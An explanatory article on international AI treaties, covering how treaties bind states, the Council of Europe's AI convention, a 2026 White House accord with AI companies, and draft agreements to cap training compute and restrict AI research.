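# International treaties on AI development and use: what they could cover and how they would set standards

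## What makes an international promise about AI a treaty?

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) is a written agreement in which states accept legal duties to one another over how people build or use AI systems. It could cover what developers may train, which uses governments allow, and which technical tests every country applies. States have signed one such treaty so far, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin policy institute GPPi, describes it as the first binding AI treaty. No treaty in force limits the development of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, has documented more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, but the vast majority are not binding.

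### The technical terms

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends much more on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, than on rules a programmer wrote by hand. Developers find those numbers through a training run, in which computers process text, images or other data and gradually adjust the parameters to improve the outputs. The result is a file that its owner can copy, sell access to, or keep on a private server without telling anyone.

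The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it takes. One FLOP is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. People write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running constantly at that speed would need about 116 days. Training runs of this size therefore take a great deal of hardware and electricity, which is why proposals for limits so often rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. However, FLOP measures the computation used to train a model and gives only a rough idea of what the model can do.

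A frontier model is one whose abilities match or exceed those of the best models of its time. That standard rises as better models are released, so a treaty could hardly just forbid "frontier models"; its drafters would have to define the term by a FLOP figure or a score on an agreed test. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. No developer has shown such a system, so a treaty would have to describe it in advance.

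### The legal definition

The rules for making treaties are set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since 1980 and has 119 parties, according to United Nations records. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. Much of the convention still applies to the United States because it restates customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty and that also bind states outside the convention. According to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a database of trade treaties, the drafters were codifying custom that was already binding.

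Under Article 2 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law". This definition excludes agreements between a state and an international organisation, but Article 3 preserves their legal force, so the European Union can join treaties alongside its member states. The difficult part is deciding whether an agreement is "governed by international law". In practice, lawyers ask whether the states took on legal duties or only announced a policy.

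A document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty, since the definition applies to a text "whatever its particular designation". In 1994 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, had to decide whether the signed minutes of a 1990 meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a treaty. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to sign anything binding. The judges held that the minutes were binding because they recorded commitments the governments had accepted, and thought it unnecessary to ask what the minister had privately intended. A document about AI could likewise bind its signatories however modest it looked, and a grand appearance would not be enough to make it binding.

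### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators first need authority to act for their state. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have it because of their office, and other delegates carry a document called full powers (Article 7). Adopting the finished draft requires the consent of all the states negotiating it or, at an international conference, two thirds of those present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule (Article 9).

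States then sign the treaty. A state can bind itself by signing if the treaty so provides (Article 12), but large treaties usually also require ratification, the act by which a state formally consents to be bound (Article 14). The parliamentary vote that people often call "ratification" is a domestic matter. A US president, for instance, can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have approved it. Internationally, a state's consent is established when its government exchanges its instrument of ratification with the other states or deposits it with the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records (Article 16). A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

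A state joining a treaty may attach a reservation, a statement that it rejects a provision or accepts it only in modified form. Reservations are allowed unless the treaty prohibits them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 19). If only a few states negotiated the treaty, and each agreed to it on the condition that it apply in full to all of them, every party must accept a reservation for it to take effect (Article 20). A cap on training runs agreed between a handful of AI powers would probably meet that condition, because no government would want to keep to the cap while a rival was exempt.

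A treaty enters into force on the terms set in its text or, if it sets none, once every negotiating state has consented to be bound (Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). Strict terms can keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states. More than 170 states have ratified it, but it is still not in force because several of the 44 have not. An AI treaty that needed few ratifications would take effect early but bind only the states willing to join. Requiring ratification by the United States and China would protect early joiners from being bound while those two were not, but it might delay the treaty forever. Under Article 25, negotiating states can partly avoid this problem by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally until it enters into force.

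A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it does not have to comply with it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must only refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. States that have already consented to be bound have the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. Suppose several states sign a treaty that caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. A signatory whose companies continue with runs slightly above the cap has probably not broken Article 18. It would have a much weaker defence if it rushed through a run a hundred times larger in order to own the result before the cap applied, because the treaty's purpose was to keep such models from existing. Where the line falls between those cases is open to argument. A signatory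 can easily end the duty, as the United States did in 2002 when it notified the UN that it did not intend to become a party to the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000.

Once a treaty is in force, parties must perform it in good faith (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 26). It does not normally apply to acts completed before that date (Article 28), such as a training run that finished the year before. But it could regulate possession or release of the resulting model without being retroactive, because the model still exists. A careful drafter would specify which of the two the text covers. States outside the treaty owe nothing under it unless they consent (Article 34), though a treaty rule can bind them if it becomes customary international law.

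### Framework conventions, protocols and annexes

Negotiators who agree on a problem but not on numerical targets often write a framework convention. It sets general duties, creates a regular meeting of the parties, and leaves the hard detail for later. That detail usually goes into a protocol, a further treaty attached to the first, which each state decides separately whether to ratify. The UN's 1992 climate convention committed its parties to general aims and reporting, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for industrialised countries. The United States ratified the convention but never the protocol.

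An annex is part of the treaty, so a party accepts it together with the main text. It holds technical material, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals that its parties must declare and control. Treaties often let the parties change an annex by a simpler procedure than the main text, which would be useful for AI. The main text could oblige parties to license large training runs, and an annex could set the FLOP threshold, which will become outdated quickly.

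The risk with a framework is that its general duties require very little and states never agree on the protocols. Whether it is a sensible first step or a way to put off the decision depends mostly on whether the key states want to go on to protocols, and choosing this legal form does not make them willing.

### How a treaty reaches a company

Private companies train many of the most capable models, but a treaty between states puts duties on states. To bind a developer, a government has to turn the treaty's rule into national law that a regulator or court can enforce. Some treaties explicitly require such laws. Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the state to do, and must set criminal penalties for violations. In some countries judges can apply certain ratified treaties directly, but only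 because the national constitution allows it.

A company that broke an AI treaty's limit would answer to its own country's authorities for breaking that country's law. If the country had never passed such a law, the other parties to the treaty could hold its government responsible. The government could not excuse itself by saying parliament had refused to pass one, because Article 27 rules out internal law as a justification.

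### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Indian news agency IANS quotes much of the text in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for risks including cyber, biological and chemical dangers and models breaking into computer systems. An internal team is to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them too, and an independent board committee is to oversee the process and make sure the company fixes the problems the reviewers find.

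The text is in writing, and Article 7 allows a head of state to act for his country without further authority, so Trump's signature could have bound the United States to another state. But the other signatories were all companies, and an agreement between a government and a company is not a treaty, however important the subject. The International Court of Justice settled that point in 1952, when Britain argued that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had the character of a treaty, and the judges treated it as a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

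Unlike a contract, which can bind under national law, the Accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the event but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an analysis of the text, reports that it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two companies could therefore hire different auditors, run different tests and both report that they had complied.

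Voluntary promises can still change what companies do, and these became more concrete after the signing. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of 2026, and would "aim to" have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can check whether companies meet these dates, but nobody has a legal claim against a company that misses one. The Accord leaves open that lawmakers may "over time" turn its steps into law. A US statute would bind the companies, but it would create no duty between the United States and any other country.

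### Declarations at summits

A summit declaration comes closer to a treaty, because its signatories are governments. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. It is a written international text that states agreed to, but they took on no legal duties under it.

Readers can usually tell whether a promise is a treaty from its verbs. Treaty drafters write that parties "shall" do something, while the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a text on supply chains for AI, opens with "We affirm" and "We recognize". In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's foreign ministry has published, the signatories "express our desire to pursue" an approach that favours innovation, and it is hard to see how a signatory could breach that statement. Governments choose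 this non-binding form because it is quick, needs no ratification, and lets them sign with rivals whom they would not trust with a binding agreement. Because the commitment is not binding, a new government can also drop it without legal consequences.

### What a treaty could govern

A binding text needs careful wording because, under Article 31, interpreters give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning in context unless the parties intended a special one. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, and called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. In US government documents, the term can now describe a tool that helps citizens navigate a federal website, as IANS reported of the new America.gov. A treaty that banned "superintelligence" without defining it would invite disputes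 over whether it banned a hypothetical machine or the whole AI industry.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the name "advanced AI agreements" for treaties on the development, capabilities or use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its examples include limits on uncontrollably rapid automated AI research, a ban on helping coups, and deals in which leading states share the benefits of AI with others. Such restrictions can apply to four different things, illustrated by the clauses below, which do not appear in any treaty in force.

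| What the treaty governs | Example of a clause |
|---|---|
| Development plans: what a developer or state intends to train, before work begins | "Each party shall notify the others 90 days before any training run above 10^26 FLOP begins on its territory." |
| Uses: what people may do with a system | "No party shall use an AI system to launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision." |
| Technical standards: how developers build, test, measure or report | "Each party shall require developers to test models for the ability to break into computer systems, by the method in Annex B." |
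| Systems not yet built | "No party shall build superintelligence, as Article 1 defines it, or allow anyone on its territory to do so." |

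## What does the Council of Europe's AI convention require?

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union (EU), that works to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In 2022 it began negotiating a treaty on AI. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, its members worked on the text with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States and the Vatican. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 but is not yet in force.

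The Council of Europe (2024) published the convention as number 225 in its treaty series. Article 1 requires everything people do with an AI system, from design to retirement, to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the accompanying explanatory report, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights. They wanted governments to apply their existing obligations to a new technology, which is why many of the articles refer to a state's other commitments.

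To see how the articles apply, suppose a city's welfare office buys a model from a software company. The model was trained on past fraud investigations, and it scores every new benefit claim by how closely it resembles fraudulent ones. Officials investigate the people with the highest scores and sometimes stop their payments.

### Who and what the convention covers

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The fraud model fits this definition because it works out a score from patterns in the claims. A simple handwritten checklist, such as "flag anyone who gives two addresses", probably does not, although people could dispute whether a long and complicated set of handwritten rules does. The definition has no compute threshold, so it covers small scoring models as well as the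 largest chatbots.

The strictest duties concern the state's own use of AI. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf (Article 3), so a government cannot escape its duties by outsourcing. The welfare office is a public authority, and the software company acts on its behalf if it runs the model under contract.

States have looser duties for other companies. If a bank used the same model to decide whose accounts to close, the state would have to "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these can include voluntary measures. Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change its declaration at any time.

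The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an official record of the treaty's status, lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds companies directly. Ukraine has chosen other measures. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to make their declarations.

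Article 34 prohibits every reservation except one for federal states, but the choice about companies has much the same effect as a reservation. The federal reservation could also affect the welfare office, because individual states run many benefit programmes in the United States. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the convention would bind the federal government. On matters that the constitution leaves to the states, the federal government would only have to inform the states of the rules, recommend the rules and encourage action (Article 33).

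### What the state owes a benefit claimant

Articles 7 to 13 set out the principles of human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. For most of them, each party must "adopt or maintain" measures in a way that suits its own legal system. Because a party may "maintain" measures, a state whose laws already meet a principle does not have to pass new ones. Article 5 adds a duty to protect democratic institutions, courts and public debate from harmful uses of AI.

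The table below applies the main duties to the welfare office.

| Stage of the case | What the state must do | What the convention leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The office prepares to launch the model | Have measures to identify, reduce, monitor and document risks to human rights (Article 16) | Whether this model needs a test before launch, because Article 16 requires testing only "where appropriate" |
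| The model wrongly flags immigrants more often than other claimants | Have measures to make sure the use of AI respects equality (Article 10) | How large a difference in error rates counts as discrimination |
| A claimant loses her payments | Have measures that let her complain to an authority and give her enough information to contest the decision (Article 14) | Whether a human official must review the case again |
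| The accusation turns out to be false | Have measures to ensure responsibility for the harm (Article 9) | Whether the city, the official or the software company pays |
| Someone outside the office checks its conduct | Set up or name an independent oversight body with sufficient powers and expertise (Article 26) | Whether that body can order the office to switch off the model |

The claimant might struggle to find out that a model was involved. Under Article 15, a state must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but she never interacts with the fraud model, which scores her file in the background. She would depend on Article 14, which also covers decisions that a system "substantially informed". The office could argue that the score only prompted an investigation and that an official made the decision. A court would then have to decide how much influence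 is substantial.

Article 14 also requires a state to provide only those remedies that its international obligations already require and that are consistent with its own legal system. A party to the European Convention on Human Rights already has a general duty to provide an effective remedy when officials violate the rights in that treaty. A state that has accepted fewer human rights treaties would have to do less for the claimant.

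Earlier drafts would have given her more protection. The first public version, from June 2022, would have required governments to consider whether using an AI system in the public sector was necessary and proportionate before deploying it, so the welfare office would have had to justify using the model at all. The early drafts also contained a right to human review. Negotiators had removed both provisions by July 2023, and the final text has neither.

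Article 16 also requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium (a temporary halt), a ban or another measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state must consider a ban but uses its own judgement about whether to impose one. A government that reviewed fraud scoring and decided that safeguards were enough would have complied, even if a neighbouring country had banned the practice. The 2022 draft had provided for direct bans on systems with unacceptable risks, and campaign groups such as Access Now pressed for explicit prohibitions, but the negotiators left them out.

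### What falls outside

The convention does not cover national defence. A party "shall not be required" to apply it to national security, but may do so voluntarily. If an intelligence service used the fraud model to look for suspects among benefit claimants, the government could decline to apply the convention, but it would still have to obey other international law, including human rights treaties.

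The United States had wanted the treaty to cover national security. GPPi, which interviewed people involved in the negotiations, reports that American officials saw this as a way to keep out governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, because such governments would not accept the obligations. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and its mandate from the member states did not include national security. The United States eventually gave way.

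The convention also excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The software company's work would therefore be outside the convention if it developed its fraud model on invented records. If the welfare office then tested the model on real people's files, the convention would apply because the trial could affect their privacy. It would apply even more clearly if officials used the trial scores to choose whom to investigate.

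A company that trains a very powerful model and keeps it on its own servers would mostly be outside the treaty for the same reason. Two provisions still apply during research, but neither would stop a training run. Article 13 calls on states to enable supervised environments for testing AI, and Article 25 requires parties to exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about risks, including those that arise in research.

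Campaign groups wanted binding duties from the earliest stages of development, and some asked for compulsory impact assessments during design. Most government negotiators resisted, fearing that rules on research would hold back innovation and arguing that the risks to people's rights appear when somebody uses a system. The argument is reasonable for the welfare office, whose model does no harm until officials act on its scores. It is less convincing for a system that could cause damage during development, for instance by breaking into outside computers. The exception for testing might cover such a case, but nobody has yet had to interpret it.

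### Who checks that parties comply

Most checks on compliance would happen inside each country, through the independent oversight bodies that Article 26 requires. Each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties on how it is implementing the convention, within two years of joining and periodically after that (Article 24). The Conference, a regular meeting of governments, can recommend how to interpret the convention, discuss additions to it and help settle disputes.

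The Conference cannot inspect a welfare office or fine a government. Parties that disagree about the treaty must try to settle the matter through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice (Article 29). A party can leave at any time, and its departure takes effect a little more than three months later (Article 35).

The claimant cannot take her case to the Conference. If she lives in one of the Council of Europe's member states, she could go to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting the courts at home. She would have to rely on the 1950 human rights convention, although GPPi notes that the judges could consult the AI convention's explanatory report.

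The rules would be difficult to tighten later because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it (Article 28). A single government could therefore block a stricter clause on companies. States that wanted to go further could write a separate agreement among themselves, and the preamble provides for such additions.

### One ratification out of five

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force (Article 30). The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe.

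On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, and the EU was still the only one to have ratified. Fifteen of the others are members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The remaining five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country is listed separately, because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 members. The three ratifications still needed from Council of Europe members will therefore probably have to come from European states outside the EU.

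Some signatories have only recently started the process. North Macedonia signed on 8 May 2026, and Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*, a Macedonian news report, says that the government still has to analyse the convention and align national law with it before ratifying. Even after the fifth ratification, the convention would take at least three months to enter into force. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

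Treaties are often ratified slowly, but the AI convention is behind the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in November 2001 and also needed five ratifications, including three from member states. The cybercrime convention had three ratifications after two years and entered into force in July 2004. The United States joined it later, so a slow start does not rule out wide membership.

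### Is it more than a gesture?

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law". Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, summarised his argument in September 2026. As a treaty, the convention is hard (binding) law, but so far it works mostly as a signal because its institutions have not started work. Governments can sign it and gain a reputation for supporting human rights without having to change their laws soon.

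Portfolio's article also gives reasons why governments might delay. Legal reviews and new legislation can hold up ratification. Some governments may also worry that the Conference of the Parties would gradually develop shared expectations that limit their freedom to regulate AI, especially if their competitors had not joined. If so, these governments take the Conference more seriously than its weak powers would suggest.

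Part of Jimoh's criticism would no longer apply if four more signatories ratified, because the Conference could then meet and reporting would begin. The complaint that the convention is too vague would remain. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, had asked for a treaty that was addressed to everyone involved with AI and included mechanisms to ensure its implementation, though it warmly welcomed the weaker final draft. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, calls the choice on private companies a "get-out clause". Campaign groups told the negotiators that most of the risks came from the private sector.

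The companies' behaviour supports the critics. GPPi found that business representatives realised early on that the treaty would create few problems for them, and their attendance at the negotiations dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft. However, some articles are less vague. A state with no independent oversight body, or no way for people to complain about AI decisions, would clearly have to create one. This would change little in the EU, where the AI Act already applies, but it could matter in a smaller country without an AI law.

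Defenders reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. The EU wanted the convention to apply to companies by default, with an option for states to exempt them. American negotiators said they could sign only if the binding rules were limited to public uses of AI, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them. All four countries have since signed. Flexibility also appealed to smaller states, and North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the freedom to adapt the measures to each country's institutions.

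Paulo Cunha, a Portuguese politician who led the European Parliament's work on the convention, made a related argument in *Paulo Cunha*, an early 2026 interview in Dinheiro Vivo. He argued that strict rules in Europe could not keep Europeans safe if the rest of the world had no binding rules, and he predicted that other continents would follow once the Parliament approved the treaty. The only new signatories between then and late October were North Macedonia and Albania.

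The defence is right about signatures, since the United States would probably have stayed out of a stricter treaty. But signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The negotiators weakened the rules on companies to attract the United States and the three countries that backed its position. By late October 2026 none of the four had ratified, and the only party to ratify had wanted stronger rules.

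## Could a treaty control what AI developers plan to build?

The Council of Europe's convention mostly applies once somebody uses an AI system. A treaty could start earlier, with what developers plan to train or research. The main reason is that no government can recall every copy of a finished model once its owner publishes the file or a thief copies it.

Governments have sometimes acted after developers had already trained their models. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials concluded that it had similar capabilities.

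A treaty on development plans could impose four kinds of duty, listed here from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Duty | What it means for a planned training run |
|---|---|
| Declare it | The developer's government tells the other parties in advance, and the run goes ahead |
| Obtain approval | The run waits until a regulator or inspector agrees to it |
| Stay under a cap | Nobody may carry out a run that needs more than a fixed amount of computation |
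| Refrain from certain research | Nobody may look for new methods that would make a dangerous run possible or cheap |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines all four duties in one draft agreement. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

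Their draft forbids superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so most of the draft's articles limit the inputs to AI development, mainly computation and research. The team calls its numbers guesses and acknowledges that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

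### What developers could still train

Article IV of the draft sorts training runs by size.

| Planned run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | The developer needs no approval and files no report |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer's government reports the run in advance, and training waits for written approval |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless an exemption applies |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

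Few hobbyists would reach even the lowest of these figures by accident. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

The separate limit on older models exists because a ban on new training runs would not cover them. Developers usually train a model in two phases. Pre-training sets the parameters using a very large body of data, and post-training then adjusts them, for example to make the model follow instructions or solve harder problems. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had openly released many of them. Governments could not stop people from using the released copies, but they could stop a company with a large data centre from substantially improving one.

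The wording covers more than this aim requires. Article II counts any training after pre-training as post-training, so a developer that built a new model within the rules would apparently also have to keep its later training under 10^23 FLOP. The draft also has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could plan nine runs of just under 10^23 FLOP each and argue that every one was legal, although inspectors could still refuse to approve them.

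### Who would approve a run

Suppose a French company plans to train a model on legal documents, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Before the run starts, France must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, an agency that the treaty would create. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total computation. The agency's staff can examine the data under supervision, while a log records what they open. If the company does not give them enough access, the agency can reject the run.

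Inspectors from the United States and China must then visit the data centre and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. French officials have no such veto, because only the United States and China sit on the council that initially governs the treaty.

The inspectors also compare the company's code with the agency's whitelist of permitted training methods. The list covers such things as the structure of the model, the procedure that adjusts its parameters and the ways of selecting or generating data. A company that has invented a more efficient procedure cannot use it in this run until the agency adds it to the list. The whitelist also helps inspectors detect forbidden research, because an unfamiliar method in the code suggests that somebody has been developing it.

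Once training starts, the company may make only small changes that the agency approved beforehand, and it must report each one. The agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

A company might well fear for its trade secrets under these rules. Inspectors are not allowed to remove data or storage devices, but the agency must share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments. Many of the French company's strongest competitors are based in those two countries.

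The institute's researchers have also published a version that would trouble the company less, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute. In this draft, an international agency decides alone. If it does not answer within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. A council of 15 states supervises the agency, and France has a seat as a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Scher and colleagues gave the decision to the two leading AI powers because they expect both to insist on checking compliance for themselves. Compared with the website draft, their version is probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept but harder for other countries.

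Both versions allow exemptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the agency's director decides which activities are safe, and either council member can overrule the director. An exempt project could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision and could expect near-automatic approval for smaller runs. People could keep using models released before the treaty.

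### Why a fixed cap weakens over time

Arms control treaties have often set numerical limits, because a number leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "excessively large". The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons, which made it harder for both to develop larger warheads. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for a cap on AI training.

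A numerical limit can still lead to disputes. The 1974 treaty did not enter into force until 1990, partly because the two governments disagreed over how to measure each other's explosions from a distance. The destructive power of a 150-kiloton explosion did not change in that time, whereas 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model every year as researchers find better training methods and better data.

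Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model as capable as one that would have needed 10^24 × r^t FLOP on the day the treaty began. That figure reaches 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size that outside researchers have estimated for GPT-4's training run, when r^t = 20, which gives t = ln 20 ÷ ln r.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until a 10^24 run matches a 2 × 10^25 run of the start date | Time until a 10^22 run matches a 10^24 run of the start date |
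|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.1 years | 7.8 years |
| Threefold | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

The last column shows when a developer could match today's largest permitted model with a run that nobody has to report. At the threefold rate, four years of progress would cut the computation needed for that model from 10^24 to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the most an owner may keep outside monitored facilities under the draft, could then train it in about nine days.

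Nobody knows the true rate. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval was about 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. A sixfold fall is slightly faster than this range.

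The real rate could still be that high. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, so their estimate leaves out most of what developers gain from post-training or from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. But a treaty could lower the rate, because researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a new method works, and the cap would prevent the largest ones.

Averages also hide sudden jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could undermine a cap before the parties had time to meet.

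### Banning the research

For these reasons, Scher and colleagues concluded that a cap on computation would not work for long unless the treaty also restricted research. Article VIII of their draft covers four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- ways of spreading a training run across many small sites, or of designing it to evade the thresholds
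- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The agency would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the agency for review. Prohibited research would have to stop, and no party could support it by funding, teaching, publishing or hosting it. Each party would also need a domestic agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish those who break them.

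Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal, but general methods are harder to classify. A team that halves the cost of training a translation model may have found a technique that works just as well for a chatbot. The treaty does not define "significantly" or "dramatically", so a division of the agency would have to decide whether the team had broken the law, and it could move the boundary later. The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is stricter and restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable or more efficient, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

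An older draft deals with the same problem without restricting research. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) also bans AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but its parties would review the cap at least once a year and would expect to lower it as training methods improved.

Lowering the cap is simpler than policing scientists, and it works in principle. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, the parties can hold the permitted level of ability constant by cutting the cap to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. But after a little over six years the cap would reach 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips can perform in less than a day. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller computers. Scher and colleagues warn that this monitoring would eventually extend to ordinary consumer machines, which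 they consider both impractical and wrong. The agency they propose could also lower the thresholds, immediately if it saw a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

The drafts differ on more than research. Miotti's text prohibits possessing and using systems above 10^24 FLOP as well as developing them, with no exemption for models trained before the treaty. Read literally, it would ban many of the chatbots people already use. The rules for systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP are looser. Developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits, but each government would write and apply those rules itself, without needing approval from foreign inspectors. The text also bans human-level AI outright, regardless of how much computation it needs.

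The two drafts also count operations differently. Chips can do the same arithmetic with more or fewer digits, and using fewer is faster. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, so a developer using 8-bit numbers could claim that none of its operations counted. Scher and colleagues avoid this loophole by counting either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If the equivalence is proportional to the number of bits, a run of 10^24 operations on 32-bit numbers would exactly meet Miotti's cap but count as twice the limit in the later draft. Negotiators would have to settle the counting rule in an annex for any cap to mean the same thing in every country.

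### Could states begin with something lighter?

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all of their proposals at once, so they outline one possible sequence of stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. The two countries would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. They would write the cap and the research limits into a formal agreement only after testing ways to check compliance. Later stages deal with how the world could eventually build superintelligence safely.

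Notification is a modest duty, but it would be useful even without the later stages. A government that knows a rival is about to start a very large training run can ask questions or prepare for the result, and it has less reason to assume the worst. It could also check the rival's declarations against its own intelligence. However, notification alone would not stop any run from going ahead.

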